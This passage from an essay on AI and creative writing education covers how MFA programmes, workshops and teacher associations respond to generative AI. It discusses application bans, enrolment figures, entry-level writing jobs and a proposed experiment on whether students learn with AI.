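Young writers often imitate authors they admire. Chakrabarty and Dhillon mention that V.S. Naipaul tried early on to write like P.G. Wodehouse, and that Sally Rooney has named J.D. Salinger's *Franny and Zooey* as an influence. They also cite the critic Harold Bloom, who argued that poets start writing because they have read other poets, and so risk producing derivative work. A student who copies another writer's sentences learns how they work, and may also notice where their own ear or subject matter leads them to write differently.

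Chakrabarty and Dhillon argue that AI imitation differs from human imitation in scale and cost. Fine-tuning a model on twenty novels takes three or four hours, much less time than a person needs to read them. They think removing "time, apprenticeship, and friction" also removes the human filtering that turns influence into an individual voice.

This is a good account of how people develop a voice, but people can still learn by imitating others even if a machine can do it too. Art students still copy paintings that a camera could reproduce. AI is more likely to change what an imitation is worth to other people. A skilful story in a borrowed style might once have won a young writer a place on a course or a first publication while they were still finding their own style. Editors and tutors can now infer less from it about the person who submits it. Students can also easily use AI to skip the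 awkward attempts they would have learned most from.

### What the debriefed writers said about programmes

In the interviews that shook several writers' confidence, Chakrabarty also asked what the results meant for the value of MFA training. One writer said the degree "pushes you to write in this very specific and sort of odd way", and that many students were English majors who had read the same books. Another saw no difference between "the homogenizing voice of AI" and the pressure towards sameness in American MFA programmes.

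The trained readers in the contest shared standards, which slightly supports the comparison, but people can agree on which story is better without writing alike. A programme also reaches only a few students a year, who can rebel against their teachers as Kesey did, while one model can influence the prose of millions of people.

A third writer thought programmes would have to favour students with distinctive styles, because AI is good at established patterns. The writer felt students already wrote with buyers in mind: "the market is inside our brains already". Selecting for distinctive styles should help programmes find people whose work doesn't resemble ordinary chatbot prose, but it gives less protection against fine-tuning, which worked on nearly every author in the contest even though the researchers had chosen them partly for their distinctive voices. Students are safer from fine-tuning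 until they publish books.

Another interviewee said MFA students who hope to teach should learn about AI, including how to tell AI text from student work. Such training might help them spot a story pasted from a chatbot, but might not help with the passages from fine-tuned models that fooled the writers.

One participant predicted that programmes would split over AI. "Purist" programmes would mostly avoid it, perhaps offering a course or two on writing in the age of AI. Programmes short of money or attention would advertise their use of it, for example as "the first MFA with an AI partnership".

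### Rules for applicants and workshops

Some programmes now ban AI in applications. Mississippi University for Women's *How to Apply to the MFA in Creative Writing* forbids applicants to use generative AI to help with the writing sample or letter of intent, but encourages them to get feedback from a mentor or writing group. Naropa University's *How to Apply* page for 2026 admissions requires applicants to create their materials without AI.

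A few dishonest applicants could do real damage at a very selective programme. If 2% of Arizona's 500 applicants sent AI-written samples good enough to reach the final round, there would be ten such applications for five places. But universities have an advantage over magazines because they can interview finalists about their work and will see what admitted students write over the following years.

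In September 2026, the English and creative writing department at Kenyon College in Ohio published its *Statement on AI Use*. The department asks students not to use generative AI for reading, writing, peer review or workshops without an instructor's explicit permission. Predictive text and text produced by Grammarly also need permission. The department tells students not to give classmates' work to a chatbot. Its teachers don't use generative AI to prepare materials or assess students.

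Workshops outside degree programmes have adopted similar rules. Columbia Fiction Foundry, a group for Columbia University alumni, rejects AI passages "of any length" and the argument that writing the prompt makes someone the author (*CFF Adopts AI Guidelines*, 2026). Its members also can't use AI to critique other people's work (*CFF AI Guidelines*, 2026). The Writer's Center, which runs workshops and classes, won't let participants upload a classmate's work to an AI system even if the classmate agrees.

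The bans on AI feedback may matter more to a workshop than the bans on AI prose. Students read each other's stories carefully and expect the same in return. A chatbot's comments might help the author, but the student who pasted them in would lose practice in working out why a scene fails, which is also how many people learn to edit.

Penalties for using AI vary between programs. The University at Buffalo's *Generative AI in Graduate Programs*, a policy for its English department, allows dismissal, although the department may consider some classroom uses. Kenyon's statement relies on trust between students and teachers and sets out no punishment. A student wrongly accused of using AI has much more to lose at Buffalo.

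### Refusing AI and studying it

In March 2026 the Conference on College Composition and Communication (CCCC), an association of writing teachers, affirmed the right of students and teachers to refuse to use generative AI in the writing classroom. CCCC's *2026 Resolutions* (2026) also oppose policing and punishing students who use AI, and ask teachers to offer alternatives to assignments that require it. However, CCCC's members mostly taught essay writing, not fiction or poetry.

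CCCC's parent body, the National Council of Teachers of English (NCTE), dissolved it four months later. NCTE's *CCCC Transition Team Previous Updates* (2026) attributes this to long-standing problems with governance, participation and money, so the timing is not evidence of a dispute over AI. Members of the team handling the closure are now helping develop materials for teaching AI literacy in college writing courses.

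The Association of Writers & Writing Programs (AWP), which represents creative writing programmes, backed the 2023 screenwriters' strike and called for fierce protection of writers' livelihoods and intellectual property. Its magazine, *The Writer's Chronicle*, has since published "Know Thine Enemy", in which a college writing instructor calls AI-generated art ethically wrong. But AWP has also hosted a teaching session on using AI in creative writing. At its 2026 conference, a PEN America panel on the threats and possibilities of AI included Ken Liu and Vauhini Vara, who have both experimented with AI.

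Other teachers want students to examine AI text without treating it as equal to their own. In its *AI Position Statement*, the University of Nebraska–Lincoln's English department argues that chatbots separate producing language from producing knowledge, but thinks students must learn to read AI-generated language critically. The University of Pittsburgh's *AI and the Teaching of Writing* page recommends a free collection of peer-reviewed AI assignments. The collection added 23 assignments in August 2025, including some in creative writing.

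The predicted split is therefore only partly visible. Kenyon is close to the purist model, while Nebraska combines criticism of AI with study of it. The NYU School of Professional Studies offers *AI Writing and Ethics (Accelerated)*, and its course description says that writers who learn to use the technology will thrive. However, this is a professional course, not an MFA marketed on AI.

### Applications and enrolment

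The available figures don't show that AI has driven students away from creative writing. In Britain, total enrolment in the subject rose from 9,915 in 2022/23 to 10,050 in 2023/24, according to the English Association's *English Studies in Numbers*, while enrolment in English studies fell by about 5%. Undergraduate numbers in creative writing rose and taught postgraduate numbers fell. The postgraduate decline began in 2021/22, before ChatGPT was released, so AI can't have started it. The figures end too early to show how students reacted to the much better models of 2025 and 2026.

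American data come mostly from single programmes. UC Riverside's *Graduate Program Report* lists enrolment in its creative writing MFA at between 40 and 46 every autumn from 2021 to 2025, with 46 in 2025. Johns Hopkins University received a record 638 applications for four fiction places in early 2025, according to an email that an applicant quoted on The GradCafe's *Application Information* page. Even if the quotation is accurate, one record year doesn't establish a trend. People may apply because they want to write, because other jobs look less secure, or because chatbots have made applications easier to prepare.

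It is also easy to misread course closures as an effect of AI. Times Higher Education's *Hertfordshire drops history, English and other humanities courses* (2026) reported that the University of Hertfordshire suspended recruitment to undergraduate creative writing in May 2026 because of low demand, but it did the same for history, philosophy, English literature and linguistics. The commentator Dragan Plavsic blames competition between universities in the title of his piece, *Market competition is hollowing out humanities in England* (2026). The British government has also cut funding for creative courses, according to Times Higher Education's *Cuts to creative courses ‘undermining government’s own strategy’* (2026). AWP's *Creative Writing Currently* reports that Chatham University in Pittsburgh is again accepting applications to its low-residency MFA, which it had closed to new students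 in 2023.

### Early jobs as training

Few graduates can make a living from their books, and their first paid jobs often train them as well as support them. A junior copywriter learns to write to a brief, meet a deadline and cut a favourite sentence. An editorial assistant or reader of unsolicited submissions reads hundreds of openings that fail and starts to recognise why.

AI threatens both freelance and junior work. Collett found that British novelists were losing freelance copywriting work, and some of the senior professionals Varanasi and colleagues interviewed were using AI for tasks they would once have given to juniors. But Collett's respondents had already published novels, so we can't infer from their losses how many beginners failed to find a first job.

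AI may also change jobs without eliminating them. Chakrabarty and Dhillon cite research by Erickson, which found that firms that adopted AI redefined workers' roles and skills instead of replacing the workers. This could still be bad for beginners, because checking AI copy takes judgement that people have usually acquired by writing bad copy and having someone correct it. An employer who hires only people able to supervise AI relies on others to have trained them.

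Clarkesworld's screening system is a partial exception, because it leaves the slush readers with stories that are more likely to teach them something.

If early paid work does disappear, writers with family money will find it easier to continue. One of the debriefed writers observed that many American fiction writers already come from relatively privileged backgrounds. Funded degrees could offset some of this, but there are very few places, and many exist because universities need graduate students to teach undergraduates. A university that decided AI had made writing courses less necessary might fund fewer places. UMass shows no sign of this so far, and it planned to raise its teaching stipend by about 6% in September 2026.

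### Whether students learn to write with AI

Kenyon's department says that AI reduces students' ability to develop their own ideas and, over time, to learn. An MIT writing professor makes a similar argument in Milli Chronicle's *MIT Writing Professor Warns AI-Generated Fiction Risks Eroding Critical Thinking* (2026), describing writing as "the training of endurance by way of sustained attention". Both views draw on teaching experience, not measurements of learning. CCCC's resolution mentions recent studies of learning loss among developing writers but does not name the studies.

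The experiments on creative writing described earlier did not measure learning. In one, ChatGPT improved university students' creative writing, but the experiment didn't show whether they could write a better story afterwards without it.

A better test would randomly assign students to write for a term with no AI, with AI feedback only, or with AI drafting. Everyone would write one story without AI at the start and another at the end, and trained readers would judge the stories without knowing each student's group. Feedback and drafting need separate groups because a student who asks a chatbot why a scene drags still has to rewrite it.

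MFA programmes are too small to run such a test alone. An 80% chance, the usual standard, of detecting a medium-sized difference (half a standard deviation) between two groups requires about 64 students per group, or 192 for all three. Riverside's entire programme had 46 students in autumn 2025. Several programmes would have to cooperate, and those opposed to AI would have to let some of their students use it.
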